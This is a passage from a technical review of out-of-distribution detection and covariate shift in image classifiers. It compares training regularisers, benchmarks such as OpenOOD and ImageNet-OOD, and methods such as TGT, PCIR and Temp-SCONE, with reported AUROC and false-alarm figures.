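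Outlier exposure cut accuracy by more than 10% on the shifted data, so the loss is not limited to artificial noise. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, whereas Zhang and colleagues found almost no change there. They trained their networks on the classes before introducing outliers, then fine-tuned them briefly at a low learning rate. This training schedule could explain the discrepancy, though the two studies also used different architectures.

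Detection improved on most of the six outlier sets but not on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. TIN-597 contains natural photographs, and the features that distinguish them from CIFAR-10 may not distinguish a white digit on a black background. The same weakness appears when the classifier gets an extra class for outliers instead of a flat target. In a small demonstration, a network was trained to classify keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans, which resemble the cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.

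The paper concludes that practitioners must choose deliberately between generalisation and detection. DUL is evidence that this trade-off is not universal, since it improved detection without losing accuracy. The conclusion fits better when detection relies on flattening predictions, as in outlier exposure.

### Other objectives in place of cross-entropy

All the methods so far add something to cross-entropy. Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, replaced it. They trained ResNet-18 networks with cross-entropy and three alternatives, five runs each, and tested them on the OpenOOD benchmark. The alternatives were:

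- Prototype loss learns one reference point per class and pulls each image's features towards the right one.
- Triplet loss takes an image, another of the same class and one of a different class, and requires the first pair to be closer than the second by a margin.
- Average precision loss ranks, for each class, the images that belong to it above those that do not.

The objectives performed similarly on CIFAR-10. For near outliers, which resemble the known classes, AUROC ranged from 87.9% for prototype loss to 88.9% for triplet loss. With more classes, triplet loss performed worse than the other objectives. On 200 ImageNet classes, its AUROC for near outliers was 74.4% and its classification accuracy was 68.1%, compared with 83.5% and 86.7% for cross-entropy. The prototype and average precision losses had AUROCs within three points of cross-entropy's on every data set, more often lower than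 higher.

Each objective was tested with its own score. Triplet loss used the distance to the nearest training image, while the others used the softmax probabilities or their entropy. Genç and colleagues therefore describe their results as comparisons of objective-score pairs. They do not study covariate shift. Triplet loss has the same form as a contrastive consistency loss, but it pulls together different images of a class instead of an image and its altered copy, so its poor results on ImageNet are not evidence about consistency under shift. Among objectives that classify well, the choice of objective changed AUROC by less than three points, which is small compared with the effect of auxiliary outliers on CIFAR-10.

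### Training recipes and the choice of detector

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) made a broader comparison in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They took 56 ResNet-50 models, trained on ImageNet with different recipes, and tested 21 detectors on each with eight sets of outliers. None of the recipes was designed for detection. The table gives clean accuracy, and AUROC averaged over all detectors and outlier sets. Its first row comes from adversarial training with the perturbation set to zero, which is equivalent to ordinary training.

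| Recipe | Clean accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9 | 88.9 |
| AugMix | 77.6 | 89.7 |
| Style augmentation | 74.7 | 88.4 |
| MixUp | 77.6 | 84.1 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 79.7 |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 77.4 | 79.0 |
| Adversarial training, perturbation size 1 | 70.5 | 86.0 |

MixUp and CutMix, which both combine two images and their labels, raised accuracy but lowered AUROC by 4.8 and 9.2 points respectively. Krumpl and colleagues found that such strong regularisation compresses the features and narrows the range of the largest logit, so known inputs and outliers overlap more. This agrees with MixUp's failure in the SCONE experiments.

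AugMix comes closest to a covariate-shift penalty. It blends several altered versions of an image and, in its standard form, also penalises differences between the predictions for the image and for its altered copies. Its AUROC was 0.8 points higher than that of ordinary training. This gain is small, but the test used clean data, which has little covariate shift for a penalty to correct. The study did not test the altered images without the consistency term, so the penalty's contribution to the gain is unknown. The result does suggest that consistency under mild alterations need not harm detection on clean data.

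Adversarial training also makes the classifier less sensitive, but to tiny changes chosen to mislead it. Larger perturbations reduced both accuracy and AUROC, which were 56.2% and about 74% at a size of 5. Because both fell together, the results do not show whether insensitivity itself hurt detection or whether detection worsened because the classifier was less accurate.

Across all 56 networks, AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original ResNet-50 and then declined slightly. The rank correlation was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it, so the average decline is far too weak to predict how any single recipe will do. The pairing of recipe and detector mattered more, accounting for 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either the recipe or the detector alone. SCALE, a detector that rescales activations, had the best average rank, but its AUROC fell sharply under some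 recipes. GRAM, which compares correlations between activations in many layers with those seen in training, lost only 1.7 points on average relative to the original ResNet-50. Comparing regularisers with only one detector can therefore misidentify the best one, as the uneven gains in SODIUM's ablation had already suggested.

Krumpl and colleagues also split the known images by whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. The softmax score separated correctly labelled images from outliers with an AUROC of 90.7%, but misclassified ones with only 67.7%. GRAM scored 89.7% on both groups. This suggests that a covariate-shift penalty could help indirectly. If it enables the classifier to label more snowy cars correctly, the softmax score should separate them from outliers better, even if snow still changes their features considerably. GRAM would not benefit in this way. However, the images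 in this test were unshifted, and the study reports no accuracy under covariate shift for any recipe.

### Broad pretraining as a substitute

A network trained on millions of varied images has already been exposed to many shifts, so it may not need a penalty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tests this idea only for unknown classes, with ImageNet as the known set and ImageNet-OOD, a collection of other ImageNet categories, as the outliers. At the usual threshold, the softmax score of an ordinary ResNet-50 accepted 77.4% of the outliers. The figure for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, was 56.2%, which is a large improvement but still poor detection.

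To find out how much of the remaining error lies in the features, the same paper trains a linear classifier on the features of known images and outliers together, an advantage no real detector has. Its AUROC was still more than five points below perfect for the largest network. The best practical detector did worse, and much of the gap between the two came from directions in feature space that do not help separate known images from outliers. In four ImageNet networks, keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average.

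A covariate-shift penalty is one way to remove useless directions without using any outliers. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. A direction that is useless for detecting one kind of outlier may be the only clue to another. A covariate-shift penalty carries the same risk, because a penalty that erases stripes also removes the feature needed to detect zebras.

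Some of the apparent benefit of pretraining is due to contamination. In a comparison of 54 networks, detection on ImageNet-OOD was much better for those pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD pictures come. These networks had already seen the supposedly unknown classes in pretraining, although the final labels left them out. Krumpl and colleagues avoided this problem by using only networks trained on ImageNet itself, and found no gain from self-supervised pretraining. Two such methods, DINO and SimCLRv2, had AUROCs of 87.5% and 88.0%, just below ordinary training. This suggests that the benefit comes more from the breadth of the data than from the pretraining objective.

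Neither study measured how well pretrained networks accept and classify shifted images of known classes while rejecting unknown ones. Earlier work cited in the 2025 paper found that accuracy under covariate shift tends to rise with clean accuracy, so pretraining probably helps with shifted images too. The experiments also did not test whether adding a penalty to pretraining would help further.

Krumpl and colleagues list CRoFT (2024) with SCONE among training methods that pursue both goals. During fine-tuning, CRoFT applies a regulariser that limits how steeply the energy score can change (its gradient). To the extent that this makes the energy flatter around the training inputs, a modest shift should change it less, and a fixed threshold should remain more reliable. The same flatness could also make outliers close to the known inputs harder to detect. None of the comparisons described here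 includes CRoFT.

### The regularisers side by side

No experiment compares DUL, or an energy loss that holds the prediction fixed, with a feature penalty such as SODIUM's. SCONE's table compares IRM and V-REx with outlier exposure, but not on equal terms. In MADOD's ablation, adding a penalty to an energy loss improved detection, but the ablation did not test whether holding the prediction fixed on outliers would have worked as well. A fair comparison would use the same auxiliary outliers for every method and measure how many covariate-shifted inputs from known classes the detector accepts and how many the classifier labels correctly.

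In the table, changes in accuracy and AUROC are in percentage points relative to ordinary training in the same study.

| Regulariser | Data needed besides labelled images | Accuracy under shift | Detection | Covariate-shift penalty in the same experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | Auxiliary outliers | −14.8 | FPR95 from 42.0% to 6.6% | No |
| Outlier exposure, 2025 test | Auxiliary outliers | Down by more than 10% | Better on most outlier sets, not on MNIST | No |
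| Energy loss | Auxiliary outliers | −8.3 | FPR95 from 32.5% to 3.6% | No |
| Energy loss, prediction held | Auxiliary outliers | +0.1 | FPR95 from 32.5% to 6.2% | No |
| DUL | Auxiliary outliers | +0.7 | FPR95 from 42.0% to 5.9% | No |
| Extra class for outliers | Outliers similar to those in use | Not measured | Works only for similar outliers | No |
| Triplet loss | None | Not measured | AUROC for near outliers from +0.6 to −9.1 | No |
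| MixUp and CutMix | None | Not measured | Mean AUROC −4.8 and −9.2 | Only AugMix |
| AugMix | None | Not measured | Mean AUROC +0.8 | AugMix itself contains one |
| Broad pretraining | A very large image collection | Not measured in the same test | Better, partly through contamination | No |

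## What benchmark studies show detectors respond to

Most of those comparisons contained no shifted inputs of known classes, or did not count false alarms on them. Several benchmark studies do count these false alarms. They mostly use classifiers with ordinary training, so they measure how strongly detectors react to covariate shift without any training to reduce that reaction.

### When shifted inputs count as known

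In Yang, Zhou and Liu's full-spectrum digits test, the in-distribution images are 10,000 ordinary handwritten digits, 26,032 photographed house numbers and 9,298 digits from another handwriting collection. When the outliers were printed letters from notMNIST, the softmax score had an AUROC of 88.8% on the clean test and 32.5% on the full-spectrum test.

AUROC is an average over pairs, so these two figures also give the AUROC for the shifted digits alone. Ordinary digits make up 22% of the known side, and 0.22 × 88.8 + 0.78 × 16.6 ≈ 32.5. If both figures come from the same network, it scored a shifted digit as more familiar than a letter in only about 17% of pairs.

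Yang, Zhou and Liu built a score from style alone, using the means and standard deviations of activations in the network's first layer. On the clean digits test, its AUROC was at least about 99.8% for every set of outliers. A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on that test without using the shapes of the digits.

Their remedy, SEM, changes the score and not the classifier's training objective for labels. It fits one probability model to the final features $x$ and another to the style statistics $x_n$, and subtracts:

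$$\text{SEM} = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n).$$

If content and style are independent, SEM's subtraction cancels the style part. SEM reached 96.7% on notMNIST in the full-spectrum test, but the subtraction contributed little to that result. Averaged over letters and clothes, $\log p(x)$ alone reached 87.3% and SEM 88.5%. The subtraction helped more with textures, scenes and photographs of objects, where it raised the average from 60.8% to 69.7%.

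Zhang, Yang and colleagues built a much larger test in OpenOOD v1.5. Its known side combines 45,000 ordinary ImageNet pictures with 50,000 shifted ones:

- ImageNet-C supplies 10,000 corrupted pictures, drawn evenly from 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths.
- ImageNet-R supplies 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys and other renditions of known classes.
- ImageNet-V2 supplies 10,000 newer photographs, whose selection differs slightly from the original.

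For near outliers, most detectors lost more than ten points of AUROC. The softmax score fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, which implies about 47% on the shifted pictures alone. MOS, which sorts the classes into broad groups, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

The classifier also labelled only about 35% of the shifted pictures correctly, judging from its accuracy of 76.2% on ordinary pictures and 54.4% on ordinary and shifted pictures combined. The full-spectrum test still counts a flag on any shifted picture as a false alarm.

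Changing the training images recovered some of the lost AUROC. The table gives results for near outliers. The SHE detector compares an input's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

| Training | Softmax, clean | Softmax, full-spectrum | SHE, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 60.8 | 61.2 |
| Style augmentation | 75.8 | 62.1 | 66.6 |
| RandAugment | 76.6 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
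| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 63.5 | 68.3 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 63.1 | 69.7 |

Style augmentation slightly lowered the clean result and raised the full-spectrum one, which would be expected if part of the clean score came from responding to style. AugMix, whose standard form includes a consistency penalty, gained 8.5 points with SHE. DeepAugment, which adds distorted copies without comparing them with the originals, gained 7.1 points and slightly outperformed AugMix with the softmax score. Most of the benefit may therefore come from the altered images rather than the consistency penalty. The augmentations did not clearly help with far outliers.

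Unlike the pretraining studies above, OpenOOD also tested broadly pretrained models under both kinds of shift together. A linear classifier on DINOv2 features beat a supervised network of the same design in every clean and full-spectrum comparison, though contamination may again explain part of the advantage.

Clean-test results have kept improving since then. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, SCALE reaches an average AUROC of 90.4% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, compared with 84.0% for the energy score. But with a ConvNeXt-T, SCALE falls to 60.1%, below the energy score's 69.4%. The paper's own method replaces an input's feature values, in rank order, with averages from training data, and reaches 86.6% with the ResNet-50 and 83.3% with the ConvNeXt-T. Since SCALE's clean results depend so much on the network, there is little reason to expect it to perform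 steadily on sketches or snow.

### Separating new classes from new styles

A drop in performance on the full-spectrum test shows that detectors score shifted inputs as unusual. Testing whether they score them as more unusual than unknown classes requires outliers that differ from the training data in class but as little as possible in style. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) assembled such a set from the larger ImageNet-21K collection.

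They removed every class above or below a known class in the collection's hierarchy, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with the known class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, because that part of the hierarchy is unreliable. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, but the hierarchy does not connect the two. They then spent 20 hours picking classes that people can tell from the known ones, so violas are excluded if violins are known. They spent six more hours removing mislabelled pictures. The final dataset has 31,807 pictures in 637 classes.

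They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for five of the detectors. The outliers always come from ImageNet-OOD, and each column uses a different set of known-class images.

| Detector | Ordinary pictures | Corrupted | Restyled (ImageNet-R) | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
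| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

(ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features lie outside their usual directions.)

All nine detectors scored below 50% on restyled pictures and sketches, so they usually rated a sketch of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of an unknown one. Corruption had a weaker effect, and five of the nine detectors stayed just above 50%.

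Some of detectors' earlier gains probably came from differences in how people had collected the pictures. On OpenImage-O, a set of outliers from another source, a detector called ASH-B beat the softmax score by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it was 0.3 points worse than the softmax score, and no detector beat that score by as much as one point.

Visual distance from ImageNet does not seem to explain why detectors flag restyled pictures, such as sketches, more readily than unknown classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured each picture's distance to the nearest ImageNet picture, using features from a network trained without labels on other photographs. They split the restyled pictures and the unknown classes into 100 groups each by distance, and fitted a line relating distance to AUROC. For the energy score, the line's intercept was between 0.85 and 0.87 for restyled pictures and between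 0.76 and 0.78 for unknown classes. The intervals were also separate for ViM and for ReAct, which caps unusually high activations, but overlapped for the softmax score. The adjustment depends on how well the features measure visual distance.

The classifier's mistakes explain some of the detectors' flags, but far from all. At a threshold that rejects 75% of the unknown classes, the energy score also rejected 61.2% of the restyled pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, compared with 19.3% of correctly labelled ordinary pictures. For the softmax score, the figures were 41.9% and 18.0%. Even enlarging a picture can affect its score. When the researchers enlarged a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. ViM had scored the original as more familiar than 99% of the unknown pictures, but it scored the enlarged version as more familiar than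 only 61.6%.

### Why this supports a penalty without proving that one works

These results are the best observational evidence for a covariate-shift penalty. They show that many networks have the fault the penalty is supposed to correct, and the false alarms on correctly labelled pictures are hard to defend as useful warnings.

The study did not compare any of its 13 networks with and without a penalty, so it cannot show what a penalty would do. A penalty could leave the energy score as unstable as before, or make the detector miss outliers that differ from in-distribution images only in a nuisance feature. ImageNet-OOD is poorly suited to revealing such misses because it excludes animals and plants, which account for many of the pairs of classes that differ mainly in colour or pattern.

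Some of the reaction may not come from training. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran detectors on untrained networks with random weights, for which no input is familiar. The detectors still tended to flag blurred pictures and accept noisy ones, while their performance on ImageNet-OOD stayed near chance. They also scored restyled pictures as more familiar than ordinary ones, so the opposite reaction in trained networks must come from training. That learned reaction is a more obvious target for a penalty than the reaction to blur.

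Switching from the energy score to the softmax score raises the AUROC on restyled pictures from 38.9% to 48.0% without retraining. Retraining has to improve on that, and the evidence for it is mixed. For example, FSCD's contrastive loss helped on a full-spectrum digits test, but it also pushed outliers away.

### When training on one domain removes too much

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Class Subspace* that many networks in practical use have the opposite fault. A hospital may train a classifier on slides from one scanner, or a factory may train one on pictures from one camera, so all the classes share the same lighting, texture and style. Such a classifier can fail to detect that an input comes from an entirely different domain, which they call domain-sensitivity collapse.

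The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear model. Let an input be $x = ya + s$, where the label $y$ is 1 or −1, $a$ is the direction that separates the classes, and $s$ is variation unrelated to the label. Weight decay penalises every weight, and weights on directions other than $a$ don't improve accuracy, so the best featuriser keeps only the component along $a$. If $a = (1, 0)$, the familiar input (1, 0) and the strange input (1, 5) get the same feature, so no score computed from that feature can separate them.

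In a deep network, the same pressure is weaker but still visible. To measure it, Yang, Kar and colleagues use the effective rank of the features,

$$r_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \hat\lambda_i \log \hat\lambda_i\Big),$$

where $\hat\lambda_i$ is the share of the variance in direction $i$. Two directions with equal shares give a value of 2. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but after training on six types of colon tissue its effective rank was only 5.2.

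The experiments used eight collections: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothes, food, rocks, yoga poses and household waste. The effective rank of the features was close to the number of classes in all but rocks and household waste. Those two vary more within each class, and their features kept many more directions.

The theory assumes that outliers, like known inputs, have almost no variation outside the class directions, but in 28 of 30 runs on the six collapsed collections, outliers had more such variation than known inputs. Collapse alone also does not predict failure. The colon tissue and food collections both have an effective rank close to their number of classes, but a Mahalanobis detector set to catch 95% of out-of-domain outliers falsely flagged 12.7% of known colon images and 52.2% of known food images.

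### Restoring sensitivity with a teacher

Teacher-guided training (TGT) adds a loss that makes the network keep variation it would otherwise discard. The teacher is DINOv2, whose broad pretraining makes it sensitive to many kinds of visual change. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's feature vector $u(x)$, subtracts the mean $\mu$, and removes the directions that separate the known classes:

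$$u_{\text{dom}}(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})\,(u(x) - \mu).$$

$P_{\text{cls}}$ is the projection onto those directions. If the classes differ only in the teacher's first coordinate, an image at (2, 3) relative to the mean has the target (0, 3). A small extra network $h$ then has to predict the direction of this target from the classifier's own features $z$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[1 - \cos\big(h(z), u_{\text{dom}}(x)\big)\big].$$

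The loss is 0 for a prediction in the correct direction and 1 for a prediction at a right angle to it. The classifier doesn't need the teacher or the extra network after training, so it runs at its usual speed.

Yang, Kar and colleagues left out about a third of the classes in each collection to serve as in-domain outliers. The out-of-domain outliers were digits, textures, scenes, small photographs and chest X-rays. The table shows the percentage of known inputs that a ResNet-50 falsely flagged as outliers when it caught 95% of the real ones, averaged over the eight collections.

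| Detector | Out-of-domain, ordinary training | Out-of-domain, TGT | In-domain, ordinary training | In-domain, TGT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6 | 13.9 | 70.1 | 59.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 35.0 | 22.7 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Energy | 52.7 | 41.7 | 73.9 | 67.5 |
| Softmax | 51.3 | 42.2 | 73.0 | 66.7 |

The gains for out-of-domain outliers were large. The Mahalanobis score gained less when the classifier was a fine-tuned DINOv2 (22.3% to 21.5%), perhaps because teacher and student started from the same features. Supervised contrastive learning, which pulls images of the same class together, raised the Mahalanobis score's false-alarm rate on the ResNet-50 from 25.6% to 32.0%.

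The in-domain gains are more surprising, because a held-out tissue type comes from the same scanner as the known ones. The teacher alone had 81.2% false alarms on this task, compared with only 1.1% for out-of-domain outliers. A likely reason for the gain is that $u_{\text{dom}}$ leaves out only what separates the *known* classes, so besides style it can keep features that matter for unknown ones. For a classifier of horses and cows, stripes could remain in the target.

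Ordinary transfer from a stronger network may also have contributed. Accuracy rose by 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food, though it fell by 4.1 on yoga poses. In-domain detection remained poor even with the gains.

### The input on which the two sides disagree

Every out-of-domain outlier in these experiments also belongs to an unknown class. The benchmark therefore leaves out the very input that full-spectrum tests add. For a classifier trained on colon tissue from one hospital, the difference looks like this:

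| Input | Full-spectrum test | Test of teacher-guided training |
|---|---|---|
| Known tissue type from another hospital | Accept | Not included |
| Unknown tissue type from the same hospital | Flag | Flag |
| Chest X-ray | Flag | Flag |

Yang, Zhou and Liu want detectors to accept the slide from the other hospital. Features that respond to a change of domain, which Yang, Kar and colleagues want, would tend to raise that slide's score too. Their results do not show how many such slides a TGT network would flag.

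The training losses of SODIUM and TGT conflict. SODIUM's feature penalty is zero only when an image and its restyled copy have identical features. The extra network in TGT would then have to make the same prediction for both. If the teacher's targets for the two images are at right angles, the best single prediction lies halfway between them and gives a loss of 0.29 on each. Lowering that loss requires different features for the two images, which raises SODIUM's penalty.

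Both complaints about existing detectors can be true because they concern different training data. Networks trained on ImageNet, which covers many subjects and settings, overreact to sketches, while networks trained on a narrow collection such as tissue slides can underreact to a satellite image. A penalty looks more promising for ImageNet. Networks trained on a single-domain collection already lose too much information, and a penalty could make them lose more.

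### Judging a flag by the classifier's answer

Wang, Vaze and Han proposed *outlier-aware accuracy*, a measure that avoids a fixed rule for shifted inputs. It counts a decision as correct if the detector accepts an input that the classifier labels correctly, or flags one that the classifier would label wrongly. For an input from an unknown class, the only correct decision is to flag it, since none of the available labels is right.

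Suppose a test has six shifted cars, four of them labelled correctly, and four deer. If the detector flags one correctly labelled car, one mislabelled car and three deer, it makes 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 correct decisions out of ten and scores 0.7. Accepting everything would score 0.4, and flagging everything would score 0.6.

The classifier labels about 35% of OpenOOD's shifted images correctly. If a detector should accept only the images that the classifier labels correctly, flagging every shifted image would be right about 65% of the time, and accepting every one about 35%. A penalty that made the detector accept more shifted images without making the classifier more accurate could therefore improve the full-spectrum AUROC while making the system's decisions worse.

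Wang, Vaze and Han average the measure over many thresholds. For ordinary training, the mean was 0.661 with the softmax score and 0.655 with the energy score. The energy score was better at detecting covariate shift, with an AUROC of 87.0% against 80.5% on restyled ImageNet pictures, but this extra sensitivity did not raise the mean. The gap of 0.006 is too small to support a stronger conclusion.

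These means look low partly because they are averaged over thresholds. If the thresholds are spaced so that each flags the same number of additional inputs, a random detector averages 0.5. A perfect detector averages only $\tfrac{1}{2} + a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the share of all inputs labelled correctly, and this never exceeds 0.75. The value at the threshold in use is more informative, and Wang, Vaze and Han find that the best threshold lies between the extremes.

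The noisy CIFAR-10 images in the InfoBound experiments give a rough idea of how tolerance and sensitivity trade off. With house numbers as the outliers, SCONE accepted and correctly labelled 59.0% of the noisy images. By subtraction, it flagged another 12.2% that it would have mislabelled, so its outlier-aware accuracy on these images was about 71%. InfoBound accepted and correctly labelled 76.8%. If its accuracy here was close to its average, it also flagged about 6% that it would have mislabelled, for a total of about 83%.

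InfoBound therefore made more correct decisions overall, but it caught only about 40% of its own mistakes on noisy images, compared with about 80% for SCONE. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful missed mistakes are. The measure weights false alarms and missed mistakes equally, which may suit a photo library but not a clinic.

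## Tests on data that changed with time, place or equipment

Most of the shifts in the earlier experiments were simulated in software, including the noise in those CIFAR-10 images. In practice, replacing a hospital's slide scanner can change colour, sharpness and compression all at once, and at another hospital the patients differ as well. A penalty that works for one kind of simulated noise may not work for these combined changes.

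### Tissue from other hospitals

Camelyon17 is a collection of lymph node images from five hospitals, cut into patches 96 pixels wide. Carvalho and colleagues used it to test whether PCIR, the penalty that matches the features of normal tissue across hospitals, helps a detector find tumours in images from new hospitals. The training patches came from two hospitals in one version of the test and three in the other, and the remaining hospitals were new.

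They added PCIR to six existing anomaly detectors and trained each with five random seeds. STFPM and reverse distillation compare a student network with a pretrained teacher, while CFA and MeanShift adapt pretrained features. CSI learns its features from scratch, and Red PANDA is already designed to remove a labelled nuisance variable. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the new hospitals.

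| Detector | Two training hospitals | With PCIR | Three training hospitals | With PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 77.1 | 79.5 | 75.3 | 77.1 |
| Reverse distillation | 74.5 | 77.3 | 70.9 | 71.5 |
| CFA | 53.7 | 55.5 | 60.1 | 60.3 |
| MeanShift | 71.2 | 77.3 | 71.5 | 73.9 |
| CSI | 53.5 | 60.1 | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| Red PANDA | 65.4 | 73.8 | 69.6 | 76.1 |

Carvalho and colleagues report a gain of 2 to 8 points, which fits their results with two training hospitals. With three, the gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.5 points and was below 2 points for half of the detectors. For single hospitals, the change ranged from −0.5 to +11 points. STFPM, the best detector without the penalty, gained only about 2 points with either two or three training hospitals.

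The gain from the PCIR penalty still compares fairly well with the gain from collecting more data. If the hospitals are numbered the same way in both versions, two of them were not used for training in either. On those two, the six detectors had an average AUROC of 64.2% with two training hospitals and no penalty. Adding about 50,000 patches from a third hospital raised it to 67.2%, adding PCIR instead raised it to 69.1%, and adding both raised it to 70.1%. The penalty didn't harm detection at the training hospitals.

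The five seeds show only how much the results vary between training runs. Two or three new hospitals are a small sample for judging how much the results would vary between hospitals. It is also unclear what the penalty removed, because the Camelyon17 hospitals differ in their patients as well as their staining.

### Controlled shifts and the weight of the penalty

Carvalho and colleagues also ran synthetic tests, in which they could change one property at a time. They trained the detectors on one type of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, in two artificial environments. They first changed the hue of the test images, then the texture, lightness and position as well. The averages below cover five detectors because CFA did not work on these images.

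| Properties changed | AUROC without PCIR | AUROC with PCIR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 72.7 |
| Hue | 64.3 | 67.7 |
| Hue and texture | 62.3 | 66.2 |
| Hue, texture and lightness | 59.3 | 63.4 |
| All four | 57.2 | 61.1 |

With all four changes, the penalty recovered only about a quarter of the lost AUROC. (The paper has a similar table for handwritten digits, but it repeats the Camelyon17 table number for number, so it is no evidence about digits.)

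As the theory suggests, detection first improved and then got worse as the weight of the penalty rose from 0.001 to 100 in tenfold steps. Even a weight of 0.001 was better than no penalty. At a weight of 150, a plot of the features showed the digits 4 and 9 merging, which is the collapse that PCIR alone cannot prevent. On the tissue images, the best weight was 1 for CSI, 10 for three other detectors and 100 for the remaining two, so a hospital with no labelled tumours would have trouble finding the best weight for its detector.

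On Waterbirds, a dataset of real bird images pasted onto new backgrounds, PCIR raised the average AUROC on the rarer background from 65.0% to 71.7%. Ming and colleagues had found that domain-generalisation methods barely helped when using these backgrounds as domains. The results probably differ because the tasks did. In the PCIR test, waterbirds were the only normal class, so PCIR compared waterbirds on water with waterbirds on land, and the background could not serve as a proxy for a label.

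### Without hospital labels

PCIR needs to know which hospital each image came from. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025) try to do without such labels in *A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts*. Like PCIR, their method learns only from known inputs, but it makes its own outliers.

The method uses a pretrained network to find the part of an image that matters most for recognising its content. To make this choice less dependent on style, it repeats the search on a slightly altered copy and multiplies the two importance maps. It then distorts a region covering 20% to 50% of the image where the combined map is strongest and leaves the rest unchanged. The result keeps the style of a known image but has damaged content.

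A pretrained teacher network learns to distinguish known images from damaged ones, updating only its final layer. A student network, trained from scratch, learns to match the teacher's outputs on known images and differ from them on damaged ones. After training, the difference between the two networks' outputs is the outlier score. Both networks also receive lightly altered versions of every image, which should make the score less sensitive to style.

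The experiments include seven pairs of data sets that the paper calls real-world. The table gives AUROC in per cent, and its last column shows the best score among ten earlier methods for each pair.

| Images | Same conditions | Shifted conditions | Best earlier method, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, hospitals 1–3, then 4–5 | 75.0 | 72.4 | 65.9 |
| Brain scans | 98.2 | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| Chest scans | 72.8 | 71.6 | 70.3 |
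| White blood cells | 88.8 | 72.1 | 60.8 |
| Skin disease | 90.7 | 70.8 | 72.5 |
| Retina photographs | 96.1 | 73.2 | 63.0 |
| Driving scenes | 92.9 | 84.2 | 70.5 |

The shifted driving scenes come from the video game GTA5, so no camera recorded them. The brain scans are also a doubtful case, because the skull is missing from the shifted set and preprocessing may have removed it.

Under shift, the method beat the best earlier method by an average of 12.7 points across all twelve pairs in the study, including five synthetic ones. Across the six medical pairs, the margin was 9.2 points, but the method's AUROC was still 13.7 points lower under shifted conditions than under the original ones.

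The ablation suggests that the gain did not come from tolerance of small alterations. On the shifted brain scans, a version trained on lightly altered known images without outliers reached 54.2%, compared with 79.0% for the full method. However, removing the outliers also meant removing the contrastive loss. According to a theorem in the paper, the method's guarantee also weakens as real outliers become less like the damaged images.

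Mirzaei and colleagues did not run PCIR, and comparing Camelyon17 figures across the two papers can't substitute for that test. Both groups trained reverse distillation on data from three hospitals and tested it on new hospitals, but its AUROC was 70.9% in one paper and 56.3% in the other. That difference is larger than any gain from PCIR.

### Change over time

Temp-SCONE, the method of Naiknaware and colleagues, adds a term to SCONE that keeps the network's confidence steady as the data change. Let $s_{\text{ID}}^t$ be the average confidence on clean known images at time step $t$, and $s_{\text{cov}}^t$ the average on covariate-shifted ones. The term is

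$$w\Big[\max\big(0,\; s_{\text{ID}}^{t-1} - s_{\text{ID}}^{t}\big) + \max\big(0,\; s_{\text{cov}}^{t} - s_{\text{cov}}^{t-1}\big)\Big],$$

with a weight $w$ that increases when the drift is large. If confidence falls from 0.90 to 0.86 on clean images and rises from 0.60 to 0.65 on shifted ones, the bracket is 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.09. A second version replaces average confidence with the share of images whose confidence is below a threshold. (That share falls when confidence rises, so the formula would then penalise the opposite changes from those the paper describes.)

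This is a loose covariate-shift penalty. It compares averages, so it stays at zero if half the images gain confidence and the other half lose as much. It also penalises rising confidence on shifted images, which one would expect if the network learned to classify them better.

The experiments use two image series. CLEAR covers ten successive periods, and Yearbook holds portraits of American high-school students from about a century, divided into seven periods. Since the rest of the objective is SCONE's, comparing the two methods amounts to an ablation of the new term. Naiknaware and colleagues present the results for both series as graphs:

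- On CLEAR, a convolutional network with the term classified noisy images better than SCONE did, but it was slightly less accurate on clean images early on, and its detection results were mixed.
- A vision transformer on CLEAR improved on both clean and noisy images, and the threshold version had the lowest FPR95 in the later periods.
- On Yearbook, at least one version of the term beat SCONE on noisy images with either network.

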